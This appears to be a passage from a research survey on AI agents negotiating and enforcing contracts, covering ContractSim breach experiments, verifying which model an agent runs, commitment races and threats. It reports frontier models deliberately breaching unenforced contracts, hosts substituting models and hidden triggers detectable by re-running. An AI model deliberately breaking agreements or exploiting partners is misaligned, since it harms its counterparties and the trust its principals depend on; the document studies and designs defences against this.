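Sajja and colleagues tested contracts with no enforcement. In their ContractSim simulation, a customer and a caterer have up to 50 rounds to negotiate a contract for pizza, pasta and soup. The contract covers 11 weeks, in which six payments alternate with five deliveries, so the last payment is due after the last delivery. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, some ingredients don't arrive and others spoil. Only the caterer knows about these risks. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated in all nine pairings, and each pairing played each of six versions three times.

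The agents agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing was uncertain, the contracts were close to the best possible. But about 15% of all the contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. In one of the two most uncertain versions of the negotiation, the average contract benefited both sides in only three of the nine pairings.

The models also did worse than a simple concession rule. Under this rule, each side starts with an ambitious target and lowers it towards the value of having no deal. It accepts the other side's last offer if that meets its current target, and otherwise proposes something slightly better for itself than the target. Most of the concessions come early. After a fraction x of the available time, the target has fallen by x^(1/5) of the distance to the no-deal value, which is 63% after a tenth of the time and 87% at the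 halfway point. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers ran it with many different no-deal values and plotted only the best reliable contracts, while each result for the models is an average of three negotiations.

The models made little use of natural language in their contracts. All 159 contracts fitted a template of prices, quantities and payments, and none included an optional clause for shortfalls, such as a deduction from the next payment. The models added more of these clauses when prompted to consider them, but this did little to make the contracts more reliable. Writing a clause that covers the likely problems is apparently harder than remembering to include one.

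Sajja and colleagues tested whether models keep contracts by giving them 180 ready-made ones. In the games shown below, the model played against a program that complied unless the model broke the contract first. The table shows how often each player complied.

| Player | As customer | As caterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
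| Program designed to comply | 0% | 3% |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment once it had received all the food. It ended up with $366 in cash and food on average, compared with $344 for the compliant program. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard. Another model read the agents' written reasoning and judged about 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' to be deliberate. These shares are rough because many of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches had no usable reasoning.

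The setting also seems to affect how often Claude breaches an agreement. When the researchers turned the same game into a deal between an AI company and a hosting provider, and multiplied all the sums by 1,000, Claude's rate of unprovoked breaches rose from 32% to 57%. Those figures are averages across both roles and several kinds of opponent.

Adding instructions to the prompt greatly reduced the breach rate, to between 3% and 13%. One version told the model not to break the contract unilaterally. Another said that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner if it breached. With both instructions together, customers' earnings fell to roughly those of the compliant program, while caterers earned substantially less than the program. No further contract followed, so the test measured how models respond to being told about future business. CoopEval is better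 evidence that repetition itself works, because its agents did play further rounds.

A prompt also gives the other side little protection. The customer's principal writes the customer's instructions, and the caterer cannot see them or stop the principal from deleting the sentence about keeping promises.

Sajja and colleagues identify a case in which an agent benefits from keeping a contract even without enforcement. Suppose a potential partner can predict whether the agent will comply, and would lose by signing with a cheat. An agent that plans to cheat then gets no contract, so it does better to plan to comply and stick to the plan. This argument fails when the partner would still profit despite the cheating. A caterer that spends $80 on a contract for six instalments of $20 still makes $20 if the customer withholds the last one. The caterer may sign even if it expects to lose that payment,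 so a customer like GPT-5.6 Sol has no reason to pay it.

### Why the results differ

Both experiments used language models that negotiated their own terms. Contracts look promising in CT-Bench but unreliable in ContractSim, mostly because the experiments were designed differently.

| | CT-Bench | ContractSim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens after a breach | The program or judge makes the agreed transfer anyway | Nothing, unless the other side stops complying |
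| Uncertainty | None about the board, and both agents see everything in the main tests | Prices, losses and spoilage, known only to the caterer |
| Standard of comparison | The same models without a contract | Calculated best play and a concession rule |
| Models | Older or smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol |

The results agree where the two designs overlap. Agents in CT-Bench also cheated when they could, breaking 32% of their promises on average when there was no contract. Agents in ContractSim could also write efficient contracts when there was no uncertainty about the future. In both experiments, agents tended to write too little into the contract, omitting squares they needed in CT-Bench and shortfalls they should have expected in ContractSim.

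Better models may write better contracts, but they will not necessarily keep more promises. When the newer models in ContractSim were customers, they broke contracts mostly on purpose, and the one that did so most often also earned the most in that role. The evidence favours automatic enforcement wherever a program can check the terms. Natural language is still useful for events that nobody can list in advance, but the parties then need to agree on who will interpret it.

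Another response is to change the agents. Marro, Huang and La Malfa also co-wrote *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), which argues that well-designed rules are insufficient and that agents must also care about one another's welfare. Suppose an agent in the original sensor deal adds a fraction w of the other side's payoff to its own. If the other side cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds 2/3. If the other side defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w, so the agent cooperates once w exceeds 1/4.

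Huang and colleagues report that this kind of concern improved results for language-model agents in social dilemmas and resource-sharing tasks. It could also fill gaps in a contract, since an agent that cares about its partner has a reason to walk around the vase. But Wyse and colleagues assume instead that an agent acting for someone must put that person's interests first. A manufacturer would hesitate to use a buying agent that values the supplier's profit two thirds as much as the manufacturer's. If the supplier's agent is selfish, the buying agent still cooperates, and the manufacturer gets 0.

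## Making agreements hold between independently built agents

In most of the experiments described so far, one research team ran all the agents on its own software, which identified the agents and carried out every contract. Two companies that meet on the open market share no such software. If the manufacturer's agent receives an offer from the agent of an unknown supplier, it has to find out whom the other agent represents, which program it is dealing with, and whether that program's statements about the supplier's factory are true before relying on the offer.

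### Who answers for the agent

An agent is usually identified by the pair of keys used to create and check its digital signatures. But anyone can create a new pair in a fraction of a second, so a valid signature alone doesn't show who will pay if the sensors fail.

To authorize its agent, the supplier has to sign a certificate with its own key, stating, for example, that the agent may sell up to $50,000 of sensors on its behalf until the end of March. An authority that both companies trust must also certify that the key belongs to the supplier, as certificate authorities already do for websites. The manufacturer's agent then checks every signature in the chain and confirms that nobody has revoked any of the certificates.

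Agents may also delegate to other agents, which makes the chain longer. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from the company Genupixel Technology, proposes rules that stop authority from growing along the chain. An agent can pass on no more access than it has, and the number of further levels of delegation allowed must shrink at each step. If the supplier lets its sales agent delegate two levels down, the sales agent can appoint a shipping agent that delegates one level down, and the next agent can't delegate at all. Agents can appoint other agents but cannot vouch for people or companies.

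Zhou's certificates also name the agent's model and contain a hash of its tool list. If an agent with a certificate for writing code acquires a web browser, the hash no longer matches, and the agent loses access until someone issues a new certificate. An ordinary credential would remain valid. Checking a certificate takes about a tenth of a millisecond. A company that doesn't want to show a rival all its tools can use a zero-knowledge version that reveals only selected entries and takes about 14 milliseconds to check. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a provider can change the code behind it without changing the hash.

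A valid certificate doesn't show that the principal can pay. The supplier may be a real company registered last week with no assets, so the manufacturer may still want a deposit.

### Which program is running

Suppose the supplier shows the manufacturer a negotiating program that is bound to keep its promises. The supplier controls the computer, so it could run a different program. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the host, whoever runs the agent's computer, as the adversary. A host can replace the model, alter its inputs or write the answers itself. The paper cites cases in which developers impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for financial gain.

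Remote attestation is the most direct check if the program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A checking service confirms that a signed statement about the program comes from genuine hardware and matches the expected program. According to *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, this includes checking low-level software such as the processor's firmware.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google and the auditing organisation AVERI used attestation in this way in August 2026. AVERI tested Google's Gemini model on questions that Google could not see, and AVERI could not see the model's weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process. Attestation is also only as reliable as the hardware's resistance to tampering by its owner, which the attacks described earlier put in doubt.

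Most agents send requests to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic rather than running their own model, and the supplier and manufacturer can't make the provider attest its servers. Grigor and colleagues address this with notarised web transcripts. The supplier's computer and an independent notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the provider, so neither can complete it alone, but only the supplier can read the messages. The notary then signs a cryptographic commitment to the conversation. The supplier can show the manufacturer selected parts of the conversation while keeping its passwords and private instructions hidden.

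Routing the messages through a trusted execution environment (TEE) takes less computation. The TEE attests to what passed through it, but it handles the messages unencrypted. Grigor and colleagues measured how long each method takes for a short message and reply.

| Model | Direct request | Through a TEE | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
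| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

According to the paper's summary, a notarised request typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. That is true for the first message, but by the 32nd, four of the five models take more than three times as long, and the fastest takes almost eight times as long. The delay grows because each request contains the whole conversation so far. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a supply contract but could matter for an agent that makes thousands of small purchases.

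A notarised transcript proves that an answer is genuine, but the host may have discarded other genuine answers. Suppose the companies let an AI arbitrator settle their dispute, and the supplier hosts it. If the arbitrator would rule for the supplier 20% of the time, the supplier can run it ten times and have an 89% chance of getting at least one favourable ruling to show. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this, and that a host could also present an old proof as new. The manufacturer can guard against old proofs by putting a fresh random number in its request. The method also assumes that the provider is honest. If the provider secretly sold a different model under the same name, the transcript would still pass verification.

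### Running the model again

If neither a TEE nor a notary is available, the manufacturer can run the declared model on the same input and compare the outputs. Many models give different answers to the same input even on settings meant to remove randomness, which complicates the comparison.

Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and measured the share of characters that matched, position by position, between two outputs. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on 98.7% of characters on average, but two runs of Kimi K2.5 matched on only 16.9%. Outputs from different models matched on 11.4%.

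The best cut-off for this measure was 14.6%, where the chances of rejecting the right model and of accepting a wrong one add up to about 43%. Comparing words instead of characters lowers the total to 41%. Random guessing would give 100%, so a single comparison is informative but weak. For prose, Zhou suggests a cut-off of 10%. That is below the average match between different models, so it would let many substitutes through, although the preprint's text contains the opposite claim.

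More checks give a stronger result. Suppose a substitute model would fail on a fraction p of prompts. It passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it has passed all of them, then with 99% confidence

p ≤ 1 − 0.01^(1/n),

which is about 9% for 50 checks and 2.3% for 200.

This assurance also requires the right model to pass every check. If it fails one check in 100, it has only a 61% chance of passing 50 in a row. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. An agent that cheats only on orders above $1 million would pass any number of checks on smaller orders.

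Zhou also trained hidden triggers into three small open models. Re-running detected the altered models at least 90% of the time in every configuration, but the alterations were easy to spot because, on average, only 5.7% of the characters in the altered models' output matched the originals'. Zhou leaves open whether the method would catch a more careful substitution.

The checker also needs access to the same version of the model and a reliable record of what the agent received. In Zhou's design, sender and receiver both sign a hash of each message, so the receiver can't later claim to have received a different one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for a whole data centre, intended for use in international agreements on AI. Devices on the data centre's cables would hash everything that enters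 or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash.

An agent that nobody can check makes every agent that relies on it harder to trust. If the supplier's agent bases its delivery date on a message from a shipping company's agent, re-running the supplier's agent shows only that it handled the message correctly, not what program the shipping company's agent ran to produce it.

### Proving that the model ran

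A zero-knowledge proof of inference would avoid both special hardware and re-running. The supplier would prove mathematically that a model with certain weights produced the output, without showing the weights. The costs are high, and the published figures are hard to compare:

- Grigor and colleagues give about 15 seconds per output for a network of 61,000 parameters, roughly a million times smaller than a modern language model.
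- Zhou quotes about two minutes for a model of 7 billion parameters, from a different system that the preprint did not test.
- noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company's review of such systems, calculates that proving took 75 times as long as running the model in one test on a small network.

If the two-minute figure holds up, companies could use such a proof for an important contract, but it would be too slow for every message in a negotiation. Zhou also tested a proof that took less than a second, but it shows only that two outputs match closely enough, so the checker still has to trust whoever re-ran the model.

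### What a verified model will do

All these methods establish which program or model produced an output, but they don't predict what that program or model will do next. A manufacturer that knows it is dealing with a certain version of GPT or Claude still doesn't know whether that model will keep a promise. In ContractSim, adding a sentence or two to the prompt greatly changed how often the same models broke their contracts.

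The manufacturer could ask to see the supplier's prompt, but the prompt may contain the lowest price the supplier will accept. The supplier could reveal only the part about keeping promises, but the hidden part might contain an instruction to ignore it. It is safer to put the promise in a short program, as some of the agents described earlier did, and verify that program instead.

Knowing an agent's tools doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou points out that a certificate can correctly record that an agent can run code without showing what code it will run. The manufacturer can predict much more about an agent whose tools only let it accept an offer, reject it or pay up to a fixed sum.

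### Whether the agent's claims are true

An honest program can still pass on false information from its owner. The manufacturer's agent may verify which program it is talking to and still not know what the sensors cost to make or how much pollution the factory causes.

The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which launched on 9 November 2026 with a £2.4 million grant from ARIA, wants to solve this problem. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives an example that closely resembles the sensor deal. A supplier uses an agent to make claims about its production process, carbon footprint and finances to a manufacturer it has never dealt with, and the records behind those claims are confidential. Human auditors check such claims today, but CCTI considers them too slow and expensive for agents that negotiate at scale.

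Under its plan, data would carry an attestation that binds it to its source, and the supplier would combine such data into a proof that reveals only the conclusion. Suppose the factory's electricity meter signs a reading of 40,000 kWh for the month, the grid operator signs a figure of 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, and the factory made 10,000 sensors. That is 8,000 kg of carbon dioxide, or 0.8 kg per sensor. The supplier could prove that the per-sensor figure is below 1 kg without revealing how much electricity it used or how many sensors it made.

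The proof is only as reliable as its least reliable input. If the number of sensors comes from the supplier's own records and the factory actually made 5,000, the proof still passes even though the true figure is 1.6 kg. The factory could also run some machines on an unmetered diesel generator. Someone still has to judge whether each source is accurate and the figures are complete, as with the oracles that feed smart contracts.

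CCTI's central hypothesis is that agents with cryptographic proofs will reach agreements that humans, or agents without such proofs, would not. CCTI has not published any results. Unraveling gives some reason to expect an effect, because if proofs were easy to produce, a supplier that stayed silent about its carbon footprint would look suspicious.

### When two sound devices don't fit together

Two commitment devices that work separately can fail together if neither can verify the other. Suppose the supplier's agent runs in a TEE and will ship good sensors only if it receives an attestation that the manufacturer's agent is bound to pay. The manufacturer has instead locked its payment into a smart contract, which releases the money only if the supplier has locked up a deposit in the same way. The supplier's software can't read the smart contract, and the manufacturer's can't read the attestation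 from the supplier's TEE. Each agent therefore treats the other as uncommitted and refuses to cooperate, although both companies have bound themselves to do so.

The companies can reduce this risk by supporting several devices. If six kinds are in common use and each company supports two at random, they have at least one in common 60% of the time, or 95% if each supports three. They could also use translators between devices. Ten kinds of device would need 45 translators, one for each pair, but only ten if each device's terms were translated to and from a common format. A translator must also preserve the meaning of the terms. If one device counts goods as delivered when they leave the warehouse and the other when they reach the factory, a translated contract may release the payment too early.

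Grigor and colleagues' agents carry an identity document that could help with the matching. It lists the model and every tool, with the method for checking each one. An agent can read the other side's document before negotiating to find out whether it has the software for those checks. The agent may still not trust the notary or the chip manufacturer that the checks depend on.

A better option is to design agreements that require less recognition. In the sensor deal, it is enough for only the supplier to make a conditional promise. The supplier's device then has to detect the payment but doesn't have to interpret the buyer's agent, and the buyer has to check only the supplier's device. Escrow reduces the need for recognition further, because two agents that can't read each other's code can still use the same escrow service.

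### What the agent protocols cover

Three protocols already standardise parts of a deal between agents.

| Protocol | What it standardises | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent2Agent (A2A), from Google | How agents describe their abilities on an "agent card", assign tasks and exchange messages | Whether the host really runs the agent on the card |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google | Signed "mandates" that record what a user has authorised an agent to buy | Whether the seller delivers what it described |
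| x402, from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase | How a web server asks for payment and how an agent pays | Whether the purchase is any good, and what happens if it isn't |

x402 is named after the status code 402, which the web's designers reserved for "Payment Required". An agent requests a service, the server replies with the code and a price, and the agent repeats its request with a signed payment attached.

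Grigor and colleagues criticise A2A and similar schemes for assuming the host is honest. An agent card can carry a valid credential even if the host has replaced the agent behind it. Zhou proposes adding the certificate and the hash of the agent's tools to the card as an optional extension. This would help only if the other side checked them.

Together, the three protocols let two strangers' agents find each other, agree on an order, show that a user authorised it and pay. They don't provide a standard way to make a promise that depends on the other side's promise, or to prove one private fact without revealing others. Even if an agent used all three correctly to buy the sensors, the supplier could still ship the cheap grade.

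### The law as a fallback

If no device covers a breach, the manufacturer can still go to court. Courts can't order software to pay damages, so a person or company must be liable under the contract.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it without human review. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, whatever the system does counts as an act of the party that uses it for that purpose. The supplier would therefore be bound by its agent's promise, no matter who built the agent.

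The model law also covers unexpected actions by an agent. Suppose the manufacturer's agent malfunctions and orders 100,000 sensors instead of 100. The supplier can't rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If the agent had ordered 120 sensors instead, the order would probably stand.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a dispute over trades made by computer programs. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's program completed trades at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled them, which the court held was a breach of contract. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known and believed, because the program only followed fixed rules. That test is harder to apply to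 a language model, since no programmer chose the rule that produced its offer.

Legal action also has to be worth its cost. If the bad sensors cost the manufacturer $4,000 and a lawsuit costs $10,000, the manufacturer won't sue, and the supplier knows this. Suing a company in another country may cost even more, and the company may have no money left to pay. Private arbitration can be cheaper. The American Arbitration Association, which administers arbitrations, introduced a Legal Context Protocol in June 2026. A company that denies its agent had authority to accept a contract could raise the same objection to the contract's arbitration clause, so signed delegation matters for arbitration too.

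Good records make legal threats more credible. In Zhou's design, the shared record contains only hashes with both sides' signatures, so the terms stay private. In a dispute, either company can show the original messages to a judge, who can check them against the hashes. The record proves what the agents agreed to, but not which sensors arrived.

### A public programme to build and test the missing parts

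The British government is funding work on many of these problems through ARIA. ARIA's programme page, *Scaling Trust*, lists a budget of nearly £50 million. The *Scaling Trust call for proposals* offers grants of £100,000 to £3 million and provides for three research centres. ARIA had already funded several short exploratory projects, including the one in which Marro's agents turned their agreements into smart contracts.

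ARIA's programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), argues that cryptography and secure hardware can let agents make contracts without intermediaries, including contracts too small to be worthwhile today. In one example, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents for the pollution the vehicle causes on their street. Drafting a contract over two pence of pollution isn't worthwhile now, so cities either ban such vehicles from a street or let them all in. In another, a borrower shows a lender her financial history and gets proof that the lender deleted it after making its decision.

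ARIA believes that researchers can make progress on coordination without first making agents more intelligent or better aligned with their users, and can start even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for enforcement, because an escrow contract holds the supplier's deposit whether or not its agent is clever. It is less plausible for the terms, because an agent that misunderstands its user can bind the user to a bad deal, and stronger enforcement then makes the mistake harder to undo. ARIA's thesis includes tools for working out what users want, but ARIA expects to spend more on negotiation and on designing security protocols.

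A February 2026 revision of the research agenda removed game theory as a core part and added work on agents that design their own security protocols. The agenda still covers when credible commitments let agents reach outcomes they otherwise could not.

The tools will be tested in the Scaling Trust Arena, a competition open to entrants from any country. In each challenge, an agent gets a task and security rules, such as not leaking certain data, and deals with other entrants' agents. It is scored on how well it completes the task and follows the rules. Some entrants take part only as attackers, trying to make other agents break their rules. ARIA plans to enter its own basic agent and basic attacker, record the rankings every quarter and award prizes worth millions of pounds.

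Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists a contract worth up to £10 million over up to three years for the Arena. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design. It was originally due to open in the third quarter of 2026 but is now due to open in early 2027.

The Arena could supply evidence that existing experiments lack, because independent teams will build the agents and some will be trying to cause harm. Much depends on how each challenge defines success. If an agent's task score were its own payoff, a buyer that cheated a cooperative supplier would score 5 and one that kept its word would score 3, so the leaderboard would reward teams for building untrustworthy agents. To measure cooperation, the organisers would also have to score the two sides' combined gain and whether each keeps its promises.

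## Checking for threats, races to commit first and collusion

A device that makes promises binding also makes threats binding. The supplier can use a smart contract to promise good sensors in return for payment, or to threaten to stop all deliveries unless the buyer pays double. Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone but can also make threats more effective. An agreement that suits both sides may still harm somebody else.

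### Racing to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The sensor companies play the same game if each insists on its own terms for renewing a contract and production will stop unless one gives way. The buyer's payoff is again listed first.

| | Supplier yields | Supplier insists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyer yields | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
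| Buyer insists | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

An unconditional commitment to cooperate only invites the other side to cheat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an unconditional commitment to insist wins in Chicken. If the supplier visibly binds itself to insist, the buyer gets 1 by yielding and −10 by insisting too, so it yields and the supplier gets 5. The buyer could do the same if it committed first.

The danger comes when each company must decide whether to bind itself before it can see what the other has done. Suppose each company has probability r of binding itself to insist, and both yield if neither has bound itself. A company that binds itself then gets 5(1 − r) − 10r on average, and one that waits gets 3(1 − r) + r. These averages are equal at r = 2/13, or about 15%. In this equilibrium, production stops in about 2.4% of negotiations, and each company averages 2.69 instead of the 3 it would get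 if neither could bind itself.

The companies would do worse on average if a breakdown hurt them less. If each got 0 instead of −10 when both insist, each would bind itself two thirds of the time. Production would stop in 44% of negotiations, and the average payoff would fall to 1.67.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AI systems could get caught in races to commit first. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how a situation arose. Such an agent threatens anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless that would invite too many more. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control the other. An agent is second if it learns of the other's commitment before choosing, so the order depends on what the agents know about each other rather than on clock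 time.

AI agents that can make binding commitments would all benefit from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing sooner. Two AI systems might separately bind themselves to punish unfair demands, using slightly different definitions of fairness, and discover years later that they have locked themselves into a war. Kokotajlo held these claims only weakly and was not certain that the problem was big.

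### Replies to the argument

One objection is that people rarely make or carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AI system can bind itself by altering its own code, which people can't do, and that some systems may have less reason to fear retaliation. Another objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would see the danger in a race to commit first. But agents in such a race gain by committing before they have thought things through, so an agent may commit before it is clever enough to see the danger.

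*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally relied on the idea that an agent can avoid learning what the other side has committed to. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

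A more promising reply is for the buyer to yield to a locked-in demand only some of the time, say 85%. A supplier that locks in its demand then averages 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 10 = 2.75, which is less than the 3 it would get from an even settlement. If it commits anyway, the buyer averages 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, instead of the 1 it would get by always yielding. The policy therefore works only if the supplier learns of it before committing, and a supplier that expected the buyer to give in may already have committed.

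The buyer could also make its commitment depend on the supplier's reasoning. Its program would split evenly with a program willing to do the same, but refuse to yield to one that locked in a high demand because it predicted that the buyer would yield. The supplier would then do best to submit a reasonable program and make it easy to read. For this to work, the buyer's program must be able to inspect the supplier's, as in program equilibrium, and the companies must agree on what is reasonable. Leskelä adds that an agent whose internal structure is easy to inspect may still have secretly changed something in its environment beforehand.

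A waiting period is simpler. If commitments become binding a day after companies post them, two companies that have both posted "insist" can see the coming breakdown and withdraw. But each would still prefer the other to withdraw, so the race may move to the end of the waiting period. A rule that no commitment binds until everyone agrees avoids this race within one negotiation, but it can't stop a company from binding itself elsewhere first.

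### Taking the lead with a smart contract

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) treats deploying a smart contract as a move in a larger game. A player uses this move to delete some of its own future options before play begins. Deleting the right ones can make an otherwise empty threat credible.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, give a small example. One player has a coin and can keep it or hand it to a second player. The second player can then trigger a nuclear war that destroys both. Without smart contracts, the owner keeps the coin and gets 1, while the second player gets 0. The owner can safely do this because the second player would never start the war. If the second player can first deploy a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin arrives, the owner hands over the coin and the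 payoffs are reversed. The second player loses nothing by making this threat, because the contract never has to carry it out.

Being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. If both players can deploy contracts, the first player's contract can respond to the second player's, so the first player can punish the second for choosing the wrong one.

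Landis and Schwartzbach call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding such contracts, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The name refers to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 modelled a market in which a dominant firm commits first. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow designs with the same purpose and find that only one is resilient.

In the vulnerable design, the seller of a digital file publishes the file's hash, and both sides lock up deposits. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract hashes the delivered file and compares the result with the published hash. Suppose the file is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and each deposit is $20. An honest trade leaves the buyer $40 better off. The seller could instead deploy a contract that sends the right file only if the buyer has bound itself to dispute the delivery. The buyer would lose the dispute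 and forfeit its $60 payment and $20 deposit, but it would still have a file worth $100. It agrees because gaining $20 is better than not trading.

The seller gets $60 either way. Landis and Schwartzbach assume that a seller will harm the buyer if doing so costs nothing, but a greedy seller could also charge the buyer up to $20 for not making this threat. The attack works only if the buyer can make binding promises too, because otherwise it could promise to dispute the delivery and then accept it.

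In the resilient design, an outside judge, or oracle, settles disputes, and a seller must put down a deposit to contest a complaint. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, so the seller could lose money in a false dispute and has no reason to provoke one.

There is an efficient method for checking two-player games in which both players can see every move. The general problem, however, is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is fast enough for large games. Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that is resilient when a given number of players can deploy contracts is still resilient when fewer can. A designer should therefore test an escrow service assuming that every party can deploy a contract.

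### Profits from ordering transactions

Third parties to a deal can also move first. Blockchain operators can profit by inserting their own trades around other people's. Specialists call this profit maximal extractable value.

Suppose a trading pool holds 1,000 tokens and $1,000 and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. An agent that spends $100 would normally receive 90.9 tokens. An operator that sees the purchase coming can spend $100 of its own first. It gets the 90.9 tokens and pushes up the price, so the agent receives only 75.8. The operator then sells its tokens back to the pool for $118. Before fees, it makes $18 without risk because it chose the order of all three trades.

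The agent can set a minimum number of tokens it will accept, so that the trade fails if the price moves too far. But if the operator can read that minimum, it knows exactly how far it can push the price without making the trade fail.

Sun and colleagues estimate that exploiting such systems could earn from several million to billions of dollars. They point out that an operator has an advantage over the other agents because it can simulate them as often as it likes. They expect AI agents to compete for the leader's position, for example by flooding a network so that a mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. Penalties may not prevent this, because the gains can be very large. In 2023, an exploit of a blockchain commitment system caused a loss of $20 million.

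### When simulation builds trust

Being able to simulate another agent can also benefit both sides. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and Bobble, a company whose AI system could invest it. If the system is honest, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. Bobble could instead instruct the system to steal the whole $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she keeps her money in the bank.

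Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to run the system in a test environment and see what it will do, and the system can't react to the test. If she always ran the test, Bobble would always be honest, so she would have no reason to pay for the test. In the equilibrium that makes both better off, Alice tests the system five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing.

- If Bobble steals, it succeeds one time in six and gets $150,000/6 = $25,000 on average, the same as its share from being honest.
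- Bobble steals 7% of the time. A test therefore saves Alice 0.07 × $100,000 = $7,000 on average, which is exactly what it costs.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the test cost half as much, Alice would still run it five times out of six, but Bobble would steal only 3.5% of the time. A test costing more than $20,000 would be too expensive to help. Another equilibrium remains, in which Alice expects theft and walks away without testing.

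Simulation has different effects in other games.

| Type of game | Effect of simulation |
| --- | --- |
| The only obstacle is that one side can't trust the other | Can benefit both |
| One side's gain is always the other's loss | Benefits only the side that simulates |
| The simulated side would gain by committing first | Can benefit only the simulated side |
| Cooperation depends on the simulated side's privacy | Can harm both |

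In Chicken, simulation can help a bully. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a party that has seen what the other will do always chooses its best response. If the buyer is sure to simulate the supplier's program, the supplier can submit one that always insists. The buyer sees this and yields, so the supplier gets 5. The buyer would do better if it could prove that it could not simulate the program.

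*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) covers agents that randomise in a way the simulation can't predict. Simulation can still help both sides if the simulator can trust partially, as Alice could by investing only some of her savings, and the other side gains enough from full trust. The simulator typically offers the second-highest level of trust. Sometimes it runs a simulation instead, and then either trusts fully or walks away.

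### Making conflict less costly

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a different remedy in 2022, the safe Pareto improvement. The principals change their agents' instructions so that, however the negotiation goes, nobody ends up worse off than under the original instructions. The remedy isn't meant to prevent threats or settle what is fair.

Suppose the sensor companies agree that if both agents insist, production will continue under a temporary contract that leaves each company with 0 instead of −10. If the agents simply learned this, they would insist more often, as in the earlier calculation. The companies therefore instruct their agents to treat the temporary contract as if it were worth −10, so the agents act on the same payoffs as before and make the same choices.

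| What the agents do | Original outcome | New outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the buyer insists | 5, 1 | 5, 1 |
| Only the supplier insists | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both insist | −10, −10 | 0, 0 |

If each agent still insists 15% of the time, the companies' average payoff rises from 2.69 to 2.93, but it would fall to 1.67 if the agents responded to the real stakes.

Tossing a coin to decide who yields would give each company 3 on average, but it isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because a company that would have won the dispute and received 5 under the original instructions might get only 1. The temporary contract can't make either company worse off in this way.

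The example depends on several assumptions:

- The agents play the same way whenever their instructions give them the same payoffs, even if the real outcomes differ.
- Each company can verify that the other has given its agent the new instructions.
- Both companies are bound to accept the temporary contract if both agents insist.
- Neither company tells its agent to demand more because conflict has become cheaper.

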